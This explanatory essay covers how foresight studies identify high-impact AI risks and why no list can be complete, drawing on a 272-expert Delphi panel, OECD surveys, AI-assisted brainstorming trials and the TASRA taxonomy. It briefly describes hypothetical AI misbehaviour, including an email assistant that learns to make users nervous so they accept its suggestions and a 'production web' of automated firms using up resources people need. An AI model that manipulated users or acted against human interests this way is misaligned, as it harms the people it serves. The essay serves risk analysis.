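# Foresight studies of high-impact AI risks, and why they cannot list every risk

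## What it means to identify AI risks, and to identify all of them

Governments, international bodies and researchers run foresight exercises on artificial intelligence (AI). These are structured attempts to describe several possible futures and what could go wrong in them, without predicting which will occur. Participants may write scenarios, scan for early signs of change, act out a crisis in assigned roles or sit on an expert panel. Much of this work focuses on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The exercises usually produce a list of risks. If experts have looked hard for ways AI could cause a catastrophe, how much does their list leave out?

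That depends on what counts as a risk, and on what it would mean to have found all of them.

### Hazards, pathways and harms

A hazard is a source of possible harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards other industries already use, and gives high voltage and disease-causing agents as examples. In AI, a hazard may be a capability (such as finding flaws in software), a way someone uses the system, or a failure of the system itself. ISO's broader term "risk source" also covers conditions that are harmless in themselves, such as poor data or confusion over who may make a decision.

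A risk pathway is the chain of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. Suppose a model can find flaws in the software that runs water pumps. A criminal group gets access to the model, breaks into a utility and stops the pumps. The city's hospitals run out of clean water, and patients die. The model's capability is the hazard, the deaths are the harm, and the events between them are the pathway. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors to model such chains explicitly, from features of the AI system through to effects on society. This detail is useful because each link is a place where somebody could break the chain. A utility that knows this pathway can disconnect its pumps from the internet, but it could do very little if it knew only that AI models are good at finding software flaws.

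The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Over 100 experts guided this review of the science, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for it. ISO's general standard defines risk much more loosely, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. Bengio and colleagues also define risk factors, which are conditions that make a harm more likely or more severe. For example, poor cybersecurity makes it easier for malicious people to obtain an AI system and misuse it.

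A high-impact risk is a possible harm on the scale of a national or global catastrophe, but the term has no single threshold. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) "loosely" defines catastrophic risk as something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. A panel that used a threshold of ten thousand deaths would produce a longer list even if its search were no more thorough, so a count of high-impact risks means little unless the threshold is stated.

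### Why identification comes first

Bengio and colleagues define risk identification as finding, recognising and describing risks. They place it before analysis and evaluation, in which assessors work out how large a risk is and whether it is acceptable. Mitigation follows, and then the cycle repeats. The most prominent identification methods, in their view, are threat modelling, which maps how a harm could come about, and taxonomies, which sort risks into categories. They also list scenario planning, expert consultation, forecasting, rewards for people who report flaws, and diagrams that work backwards from an incident to its causes. They say the purpose is to cover both well-understood risks and future ones that are uncertain or poorly characterised.

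The later stages can only address risks that the first one has identified. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes the main goal of risk assessment as understanding how severe and how likely a potential harm is, so that developers and governments can rank risks and decide which ones require action. Critics can see and challenge a probability that an assessor has set too low, but an omitted risk has no number to challenge, and usually no budget or person in charge either.

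Current practice focuses mostly on the later stages. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) distinguishes identification, which uncovers potential harms, from assessment, which quantifies them. It observes that assessors mostly judge risks that have already been identified and rarely aim to find new ones. AI developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will handle severe risks, follow the same pattern. Bengio and colleagues found that most of them concentrate on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour by AI systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) separately grades whether a developer looks for other risks. One framework scored zero on that item because it contained no procedure, internal or external, for finding new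 risks before deployment.

Risk identification and risk analysis overlap. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many techniques serve both. For example, Bengio and colleagues classify the Delphi study, an anonymous expert survey in several rounds, as an analysis technique, but note that researchers have also used it to explore possible futures.

### Foresight and forecasting

Foresight explores what could happen, while forecasting estimates how likely it is. Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Asking Better Questions*, define forecasting as making explicit, quantifiable predictions to narrow in on the most likely outcomes. Foresight instead widens the range of outcomes considered. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of scenario writing about generative AI in the news, distinguishes predictive scenarios (what will happen?) from explorative ones (what can happen?) and normative ones (how could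 we reach a given target?), and recommends explorative scenarios for assessing the effects of AI.

Bengio and colleagues use both approaches in one chapter. They present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent rapid rate, or accelerates until AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. All four are considered plausible, and none is assigned a probability. They also report a pilot study that asked forecasters for the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction.

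The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than two, but both were for an event that someone had already described to them. Forecasting depends on foresight, even if that foresight is informal, because neither group could have given a number for an event nobody had thought of.

Forecasting and risk identification also fail in different ways. A forecaster is doing badly if their 90% predictions come true only half the time. Koessler and Schuett warn that there is little evidence that the scenarios organisations write come true, and that nobody should rely on them as predictions. This would be a damning flaw in a forecast, but it is less serious for risk identification, because a scenario that never happens may still have exposed a real danger, and may even have helped somebody prevent it. Risk identification fails more clearly when a disaster happens that none of the scenarios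 included.

In practice, the methods inform each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single estimate. It also advises them to ask conditional questions, such as how a different investment policy would change the timeline. Bengio and colleagues count forecasting as one way to identify risks.

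### Three senses of "complete"

Suppose a panel claims that its list of AI risks is complete. It could mean at least three things.

Identifying all AI risks could mean category coverage, where every possible risk falls under some heading on the list. This is the easiest kind of completeness to achieve, because logic alone can guarantee it. Any harm from AI is either intended by somebody or not, so those two headings cover everything, including events that no one has imagined.

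Pathway coverage is far more demanding because the list must describe every specific chain of events. The number of chains depends on how finely one divides them. For example, the same attack on the water supplies of two cities could count as one pathway or two. A workable standard is to count a pathway as covered when its description is specific enough for somebody to act on. A risk without such a description is unlisted, even if it falls under one of the headings.

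The third sense is harm coverage, the share of total expected harm that the listed risks account for. For each pathway, multiply the probability that it occurs by the harm if it does. Then

harm coverage = (sum over listed pathways) ÷ (sum over all pathways).

An invented example shows how far apart the three can lie. A ministry lists the ways in which AI could kill at least 10,000 people in its country over the next ten years. It uses the two headings above, intended and unintended, and describes four pathways under them. Imagine also an observer who knows everything, and who can see that there are really twenty pathways, with these values:

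| Pathway | On the list? | Chance in ten years | Deaths if it occurs | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI to design a pathogen | Yes | 1% | 400,000 | 4,000 |
| Attackers use AI to shut down the power grid in winter | Yes | 2% | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| An AI system that balances the grid fails | Yes | 1% | 60,000 | 600 |
| Medical software recommends wrong doses nationwide | Yes | 2% | 20,000 | 400 |
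| Water, food and hospital systems all depend on one model, and a faulty update stops them in the same week | No | 1% | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| Fifteen smaller pathways | No | 1% each | 20,000 each | 3,000 |

Category coverage is 100%, because each of the twenty pathways fits under "intended" or "unintended". Pathway coverage is 20%, because the list includes only 4 of the 20. Those four account for 6,000 of the 12,000 expected deaths, so harm coverage is 50%. The ministry could truthfully call its list complete because it covers every category, even though it omits 16 of the 20 pathways.

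The improvement depends heavily on which omissions the ministry fixes. Adding the faulty update raises pathway coverage only from 20% to 25%, but it raises harm coverage from 50% to 75%. Adding five of the smaller pathways instead raises pathway coverage to 45% but harm coverage to only about 58%, so a longer list can be worse for someone who cares about deaths.

The ministry cannot do this calculation because the denominator includes pathways it does not know about, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the chance of the faulty update were 10% instead of 1%, total expected deaths would rise to 39,000 and the harm coverage of the same list would fall to about 15%. Any figure for the harm coverage of a real list is therefore an estimate that depends on assumptions about what is missing.

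The grading of developers' frameworks also distinguishes categories of risk from pathways to harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* asks companies to look for new risk domains and for new ways harm could arise within domains they already track. Its example is a model that can take in much more text at once, learns better from that text, and so poses a different risk within the same domain.

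### Known gaps and risks nobody has thought of

A list can also be weak because it may name a risk that its compilers do not understand. Wisakanto and colleagues sort AI risks by whether assessors are aware of the risk and whether they understand it. Sudden jumps in capability are their example of a risk that people expect but cannot describe precisely. Because this gap is known, researchers can study it, write scenarios about it and argue over its probability. They cannot do the same for a failure that arises from a combination of factors nobody has considered. For such failures, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend exploring ways in which systems can fail, repeating the assessment as things change, and leaving a generous margin in the estimate of total risk.

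Their scheme also includes risks that are understood in theory but that current testing misses. The faulty update in the ministry's example might be one. Engineers at the water company may know that they depend on the same model as the hospitals, but nobody at the ministry has asked them. The risk is foreseeable, and better consultation could add it to the list.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies the same scheme to the standard tests of AI models' safety. It found that they emphasise familiar, well-understood risks. Another 33 tests cover risks that people anticipate without fully understanding, five cover risks that are documented but overlooked in practice, and two cover behaviour that nobody had foreseen. The figure of two needs careful reading, because a test for a named behaviour tests for something already known. These two tests differ from the others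 in having methods open-ended enough to reveal surprises, such as AI agents that follow one another like a herd.

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for longer. They estimate the probability of sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core, and the US regulator, the NRC, uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for what their models leave out. Its draft guidance applies the term both to phenomena that nobody has recognised and to factors that engineers have identified but have no agreed method for including. Engineers can research a method for a known factor, but someone must first notice an unrecognised phenomenon. In the revised guidance, the NRC includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action among its responses, and so accepts that analysis in advance will not catch everything, even for a machine with a fixed design on a fenced site.

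People who work on high-impact AI risks draw different lessons from this. Some rely on foresight exercises and try to improve them. Others build lists that aim to be complete. Critics say no list of AI risks could be complete, and others would rather prepare for risks that nobody has listed. A person can hold several of these views at once. Only the people who aim for complete lists and their critics directly contradict each other, and only if they mean the same kind of coverage.

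## The case for expert panels and AI-assisted brainstorming

People can improve foresight exercises by asking more experts and combining their answers more carefully. They can also ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to suggest risks that a human group might miss. Researchers published tests of both approaches in 2026. The expert panel was very large and produced alarming numbers, but its members were rating a list of risks that other people had written. The language models helped people write longer lists, though it is unclear how many of the extra risks were new.

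### Why anonymous rounds should beat a committee

Suppose a ministry asks twelve experts in a meeting for the chance that AI enables a catastrophic cyberattack. The most senior member speaks first and says 5%. A junior colleague who would have said 25% now says 10%, or says nothing. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) explain that such meetings lose ideas because people have to wait while others talk, and because they hold back out of worry about what colleagues will think.

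In a Delphi study, each expert makes the same judgements alone, then sees the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), this reduces the influence of status and conformity. It also resolves disagreements that arise only because experts read a definition differently.

Some simple statistics show why the private first answers matter. Suppose each expert's estimate is typically wrong by σ percentage points, and ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors. The typical error in the average of n experts is then

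σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If σ is 10 points and the experts' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the average of 100 experts is typically wrong by 1 point. If ρ is 0.25, perhaps because they have all read the same papers or listened to the same senior colleague, the typical error is about 5 points, and recruiting another thousand experts would barely reduce it.

Experts can lose some of this independence in the later rounds, because they now know what everyone else thinks. Revising helps if a good argument changes their minds, but not if they just move towards the middle of the group's answers. A Delphi study therefore circulates the experts' reasons as well as their numbers.

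None of this proves that a Delphi panel is more accurate about AI than a committee. Saeri and colleagues did not run a committee alongside their panel, and the five-year period they asked about ends in 2030.

### Three rounds with 272 experts

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study with the University of Queensland. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, who worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all three. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis.

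The panel rated 24 categories of risk from an existing taxonomy. For most questions, experts answered only about categories they said they knew well, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

Imagine a specialist in hospital data on this panel. In September she reads the definition of "loss of privacy" and rates how vulnerable each of 14 industries is to it, from 1 to 5. She gives health care a 2 and explains that hospitals control access to their records tightly. The researchers then compile everyone's answers. In October she receives a chart of the panel's ratings, along with the written comments and a summary of them. Most people chose 4, and one of them points out that doctors paste patient notes into outside chatbots. Her own 2 is already filled in, and she can keep it or change it. In November she sees the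 October results and gets another chance to revise. (The real panel's median rating for health care and privacy was 4.)

To rate severity, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. This format shows how uncertain each expert is, which a single score would not. An expert who is sure that a harm will be substantial could give the same average score as one who thinks it will be either negligible or catastrophic.

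They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep doing what they already do and add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept this description short and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-wide damage to something like democracy or privacy. The scale covered ten kinds of harm.

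### What the panel concluded

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 categories more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The team put this finding first in its public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. These are the five categories with the highest expected severity:

| Category | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
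|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse or from an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. First and fifth place differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so the order of the top five means very little.

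Five categories stayed above 10% even with mitigations. Three of them appear in the table: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation. The other two were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). No category fell below 5%. Mitigations lowered the figures for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics the most, by about 10 percentage points each. Saeri and colleagues caution that this does not show these risks are easier to fix, because risks that start higher have more room to fall.

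The panel agreed more about who is vulnerable to these risks than about how severe they are. It judged AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and gave developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies the most responsibility for acting. The researchers counted a rating as agreed only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median. By that test, the panel agreed on 81% of the cases where its median was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". On severity, experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe.

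All the experts, regardless of specialism, also named the three categories that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Random choices would have given each category about 12.5%. The top category got roughly twice that, but almost three-quarters of the panel did not choose it. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth for severity.

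### How much weight the percentages can bear

The chance of at least one of the 18 catastrophes depends on how the risks are related, because the same war or faulty AI model could cause several of them at once. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the combined chance would be 85%. It could be as low as 21.5%, the largest single figure, if the catastrophes always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it would be high.

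The threshold also covers very different events. Few people would consider a financial loss of $100 billion as bad as a million deaths. The researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion and raised it after a pilot, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. But the "severe" level stops at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss now has no level. The researchers accept that the thresholds for different harms may not match, and that small changes to them could move some categories across the 10% line.

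The choice of experts can also bias the results. The panellists know about AI risks, but they do not have track records as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which domain experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be unusually worried about it, and each expert rated the areas they had chosen to specialise in. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. A bigger panel does not average out shared biases like these.

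The panel's estimates are hard to compare with forecasters' estimates because the questions differ. The researchers mention tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those are for much worse events, such as one that kills 800 million people. They say their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which is a loose standard because a forecast of 2% would agree with a panel estimate of 20%.

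The researchers argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, such as those for US dams. Even if the panel overestimated the risks fivefold, a 2% chance would still justify a lot of preventive work. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that these categories deserve attention, though the individual percentages are weak evidence of how likely each catastrophe is.

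### The panel could not add to its list

The study had 272 participants and three rounds, and its panel ranked 24 categories that the researchers had fixed in advance. Panel members could disagree about every category and explain why in writing, but more participants, more rounds or even unanimous agreement would not have shown that the list was complete.

Finding risks also requires a different way of combining answers than ranking them does. Averaging many people's judgments of the same item improves a ranking because their errors cancel. But one person is enough to identify a new risk, and averaging can hide that person's idea. If one engineer among 272 knows that hospitals and water companies depend on the same AI model, her answer barely moves the average for a broad category such as "lack of robustness". To use her knowledge, the researchers would have to let her add this dependency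 and then ask everyone else about it.

The categories were also broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" included both national autonomous weapons programmes and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. Two experts could give it the same probability while thinking of different events. A government therefore cannot tell from the panel's 21% which pathways to block. The researchers considered narrower categories but decided they would make an already long survey unmanageable.

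A study can list a risk and still fail to assess it properly, as happened with AI welfare. One of the 24 categories covered the treatment and possible rights of AI systems that might be sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as suffering. Forty-eight panellists said they had expertise in it. But the severity scale described harm to people, property, institutions and the environment, not to AI systems, so experts were told to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and several said their scores reflected confusion about the question rather than a view of the risk.

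The other questions had the same problem. Experts had to say which of seven kinds of actor, such as developers, users and members of the public, were vulnerable, but AI systems were not among them. When asked who was responsible for addressing the risk, experts disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to humans. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned that its low scores do not mean it is unimportant. But they included it in their finding that all 24 categories carry at least a 5% risk of catastrophe.

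The researchers discovered this problem because the survey had a row for AI welfare, and people complained when they tried to fill it in. A panel is much more likely to notice a badly worded question than a missing one, and the survey had no row for animals. The severity scale also left animals out, and the researchers say the study probably undercounts risks to them.

### How the OECD let experts suggest items

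In 2023, the OECD took a different approach by having its Expert Group on AI Futures, whose co-chairs included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, help write a survey before answering it. Staff gathered ideas from existing research and discussions at earlier events. Members then commented on the draft items and suggested changes in a written brainstorming and validation exercise. This produced 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions, according to the OECD's summary of the group's September 2023 meeting.

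Members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded governments could do about it. Staff also measured how much the scores for each item varied, so that the group could discuss the items it disagreed on most.

This design could have led the panel to include the engineer's hospital example, because a member who noticed a gap could ask for a new item. But it could not show when the list was complete. Some members worried that the early results reflected people's tendency to favour what they already know. They thought topics such as AI safety had scored highly partly because those topics were easy to grasp, and suggested that the OECD describe a few possible futures to help people think beyond familiar ideas.

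To build scenarios, the staff narrowed the list again, taking the 20% of items that members considered most important and keeping those in the top half for actionability. The resulting "undesirable futures" were familiar: weak governance of high-risk models, misuse by malicious actors, a race to the bottom on safety, and benefits and power in the hands of a few. Filtering for actionability makes sense for choosing policies, but it tends to exclude unfamiliar risks, because people rarely know what to do about a danger they have only just heard of. Members asked the OECD to make clear that low actionability did not mean low priority.

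### Language models as brainstorming partners

If people tend to suggest what they already know, a language model might help them think more widely. Three 2026 papers tested this. Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs co-wrote all three, and two share some data, so their findings are not independent.

All three used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method that follows chains of consequences. Participants write a development in the middle of a page, such as "most people have a chatbot companion", and ask what happens next. One answer might be that people confide in chatbots instead of friends. Participants then ask the same question about each answer. In this example, friendships could weaken, and later fewer people could have anyone to call in an emergency. Most exercises stop after three rings of consequences.

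In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had a language model play all the participants. The simulated group considered four products: a chatbot companion, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead person, and a hypothetical app for ordering one's own death. It went through the wheel 30 times for each product. The researchers removed duplicates and kept the consequences that could spread through society, which left 103 risks. They also ran the exercise with 42 experts and 42 members of the public, some of whom could ask an AI for suggestions. The human participants produced 89 risks.

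Specialists then rated both sets for qualities such as likelihood, severity, novelty and how far the effects would spread. The human experts' risks seemed more likely to happen but were usually narrower, and the public's were more emotional. In the narrowest human set, only 24% of the risks were systemic. Some of this gap may come from how the researchers filtered the model's output. Seven leading specialists also reviewed 85 of the model's risks for the toy, the griefbot and the death app, and added 19 that were missing from its list.

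Govers and colleagues studied a model that assisted human teams. They ran ten workshops with 54 people, some with an AI tool and some without. Six teams considered a chatbot companion and four considered software for allocating donated kidneys. The tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gave hints when a team asked and could also group similar ideas and find related real-world incidents. Five raters scored each idea for qualities including plausibility, severity and novelty, with novelty rated from 1 (mundane) to 3 (imaginative).

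For the chatbot, the teams with AI listed 48% more ideas than the teams without it, counting benefits and ways to reduce risks as well as the risks themselves. They listed 20% more risks (96 compared with 80). Their risks scored higher for plausibility and severity but almost the same for novelty (1.83 and 1.80). For the kidney software, the teams listed 46 risks with AI and 42 without. The AI-assisted teams' risks were more specific to the product but not significantly more novel. Each condition had only three chatbot teams and two kidney teams, so one unusually talkative team could account for much of the difference in the counts.

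Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, tried to get less predictable ideas by changing who talks to whom. Their system begins with five simulated roles, such as developer and regulator, and asks each one who else the product affects. This brings in parents, pharmacists and others. The simulated people form clusters with a few links between them, and each person shares the risks they identify with their contacts. The system then gives priority to risks from people who connect otherwise separate clusters. On a five-point scale, the ideas scored 3.48 for novelty, compared with 2.32 when a single model wrote a list and 2.98 when several simulated people talked without this structure. The ideas were also rated higher for overall quality.

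### Do the models add anything new?

A novelty score reflects how surprising an idea seems to a rater, who may not have read about it. The simulated parent produced the most novel risk that Zhou and colleagues highlight, which is that people might rely too heavily on a chatbot and their social lives might suffer. It received the top score of 5, but the researchers note that earlier literature had described this harm. Human practitioners had also raised it in the workshops that supplied the comparison data, and overreliance was one of the 24 categories in the Delphi study.

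Zhou and colleagues' scoring method makes the problem worse. They started with 244 risks from human practitioners, found matches for 108 in the systems' output, and used only these in the evaluation. A risk that a model generated but no practitioner mentioned could not contribute to the novelty score, although it would be the best evidence that models widen a list. The other 136 human risks had no match, so the systems missed more than half of what the practitioners found.

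Govers and colleagues built their tool partly to bring in published knowledge. Its instructions included a taxonomy of AI risks, so that it could suggest categories the team had missed, and it drew on a database of past AI incidents. Risks that are already in print can still be very useful suggestions, because a particular team may only need risks that are new to them. In the earlier example of the ministry, the faulty update was missing because nobody had asked the engineers, and a reminder from a model could have fixed that.

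The best evidence that models can widen a list of risks comes from a second experiment by Zhou and colleagues. They gave 11 teams of young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, a starting list of risks and asked them to complete a Futures Wheel. Six teams' lists came from the simulated network and five came from human practitioners. Teams with the model's list found 21.1 risks on average, compared with 15.6 for teams with the practitioners' list. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference was in second- and third-order consequences.

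The teams that started from the model's list also found an average of 3.5 risks involving failures or limitations of the AI system itself, while the other teams found none. The researchers counted these risks and sorted them with the same taxonomy as the Delphi study, but did not check how plausible they were or whether they had already been published. The experiment therefore suggests that a model can help people find more pathways within existing categories, but it was not designed to find missing categories.

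The papers also disagree about which kinds of risk AI models are good at finding. Fröhling and colleagues found that their model produced more systemic risks than people did, while Govers and colleagues noticed that the human ideas were more systemic and longer-term and that the AI mostly suggested failures of the technology. The difference probably comes from the instructions, since Fröhling and colleagues made their model follow chains of consequences, whereas the tool in the Govers workshop mainly offered hints and filled gaps.

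Workshop participants preferred to develop their own ideas before asking the AI, and some worried that its suggestions would steer them away from ideas they might otherwise have had. One said the team became less critical of the tool when time was short. In a sensible exercise, people would therefore write a list of risks first and then ask a model to extend it. Specialists would then have enough time to reject bad suggestions and add what is still missing.

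It is less clear how well AI-assisted brainstorming would work for high-impact risks. The experiments covered companions, toys, griefbots, a death app and kidney allocation, and none involved looking for ways AI could kill thousands of people at once. Govers and colleagues found that AI helped least with the kidney software, where specialist knowledge mattered most. They ran those workshops in June and July 2025, and newer models may do better, but working out how AI could cause a disaster through a power grid or a biology laboratory also requires specialist knowledge.

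## The case for lists designed to be complete

Panels and language models can list a risk only after a person or a model has come up with it. A list can instead start from a set of headings. If the headings divide up everything that could happen, every risk has a place before anyone imagines it, and people can work through the headings one at a time. This helps because an empty heading is much easier to notice than an idea nobody has had.

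### Dividing up every possible harm

The clearest example comes from two computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort every harm that AI could do to a whole society into six types. Their decision tree starts with such a harm and asks up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. The first "no" settles the type:

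| Question about the AI's creators | Type of harm if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did they expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference |
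| Were they acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation |

Five yeses lead to the sixth type, state weaponisation.

In the 2010 "flash crash", trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion within minutes. No single group was accountable for the algorithms, so the crash is Type 1. For Type 2, Critch and Russell imagine a chatbot that advises people about stress. Its makers test it on individuals and expect a modest effect, but whole groups of friends then get the same advice and leave their jobs and colleges together. In one of their Type 3 stories, a company with over a billion users launches an email assistant, which learns that people accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous. If managers found out and carried on because the product was profitable, the harm would become Type 4.

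Each question has only two possible answers, so the tree assigns every harm to one of the six types. Covering every harm is harder than it looks. Critch and Russell point out that an earlier scheme by Roman Yampolskiy assumed that an AI system's creators share one intention, so it had no place for harms that arise between several systems whose makers wanted different things. Critch and Russell ask about this case first, and describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other types leave something out.

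The tree therefore gives complete category coverage, but very little pathway coverage. In the invented example from the start, the ministry's list omitted a faulty update to a model that water, food and hospital systems all depend on. That disaster is Type 3, "worse than expected", if one company made the model, expected it to matter to society and did not expect it to do harm. An official who read that heading would learn nothing about water or hospitals, and could not act on it.

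The questions also concern an AI system's creators, who are often not its users. Suppose terrorists plan an attack with a company's ordinary chatbot. The company intended no harm, so on a literal reading the attack belongs under "worse than expected" or "wilful indifference", alongside the email assistant. That classification makes sense for deciding what the company should have done, but it would not help police looking for attackers.

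Critch and Russell acknowledge that completeness is of little use by itself. They imagine a taxonomy that divides harms into those that occur on a prime-numbered day of the month and those that occur on any other day, which covers every harm but helps nobody. The ministry could make its list complete in the same unhelpful way by adding a row that reads "anything else". Critch and Russell consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful ways to respond.

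By that test, Type 1 does well, because it prompts people to look for harms with no obvious culprit. Critch and Russell use it to describe a "production web" of fully automated companies. Competition pushes managers to hand decisions to software, since automated firms work faster and more cheaply. Eventually the companies supply one another with materials, machines and electricity, and no longer need human customers. They use up farmland and drinking water that people need to survive. No company intends this or could prevent it alone.

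Even so, somebody had to imagine the story, because the heading did not supply it. Critch and Russell give only one or two stories for each of the first four types. Their tree also leaves out distinctions that other people care about. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the tree does not separate catastrophes by how many people were involved in causing them, and does not explicitly consider the death of everyone. Human extinction could fall under any of the six types, so a government that worried most about extinction would need a different tree.

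### Pooling existing lists

One group may identify risks that another missed. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) merged 74 published classifications of AI risk into a single database. The 24 categories in the Delphi study came from this project.

The team found 17,288 records through database searches, citations and experts. With help from machine-learning software, they screened 7,945 of them and stopped when further reading seemed unlikely to turn up anything relevant. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. They later added another 31 that experts suggested.

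They copied 1,725 risks from these documents, keeping the original wording as far as possible. They then tried to sort the risks into an existing taxonomy and changed its headings where risks did not fit, repeating this until it could hold all the relevant ones. The taxonomy now has seven domains, such as "privacy and security" and "malicious actors and misuse", divided into 24 subdomains. A second taxonomy sorts the same risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release.

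TASRA's headings are logically exhaustive, so any harm fits under one of them. The Repository's subdomains cover the risks that people have already written down, so a new kind of risk might need a new subdomain. The team can add one, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) invites the public to suggest additions through a form.

Slattery and colleagues did not assign a subdomain to 219 of the database's 1,725 entries, or 13%, because they lacked detail or did not meet the definition of a risk. For example, one source listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk. The team also considered descriptions such as "damage to political and economic institutions" too broad to classify. Setting vague entries aside is sensible, although a vague entry may be an early description of something nobody yet understands.

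The taxonomy of causes has an "other" option for each question, for entries that don't fit the main answers. It lists "other" as the responsible party for about 21% of the risks it classifies, either because the source was unclear or because people and AI systems caused the harm together. This option is more useful than the ministry's "anything else" row because it contains specific entries, which researchers can read to decide whether some of them deserve their own heading.

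Pooling is powerful if the lists are independent. Suppose a particular risk has only a 5% chance of appearing on any one list. If 74 groups write their lists independently, the chance that all of them omit it is

0.95^74 ≈ 2%.

The real chance that every list misses the risk will be higher if the groups read one another's work, because they will then tend to miss the same things. Recruiting more experts barely helps a panel whose members share the same errors for the same reason. More lists will also not help if nobody has thought of the risk.

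Slattery and colleagues excluded documents in languages other than English and documents that covered only one sector or one category of risk. This is reasonable for a study that compares broad classifications. But the first description of a new danger may well appear in a specialist paper on that danger alone, and the danger could not enter the Repository until someone included it in a broader list.

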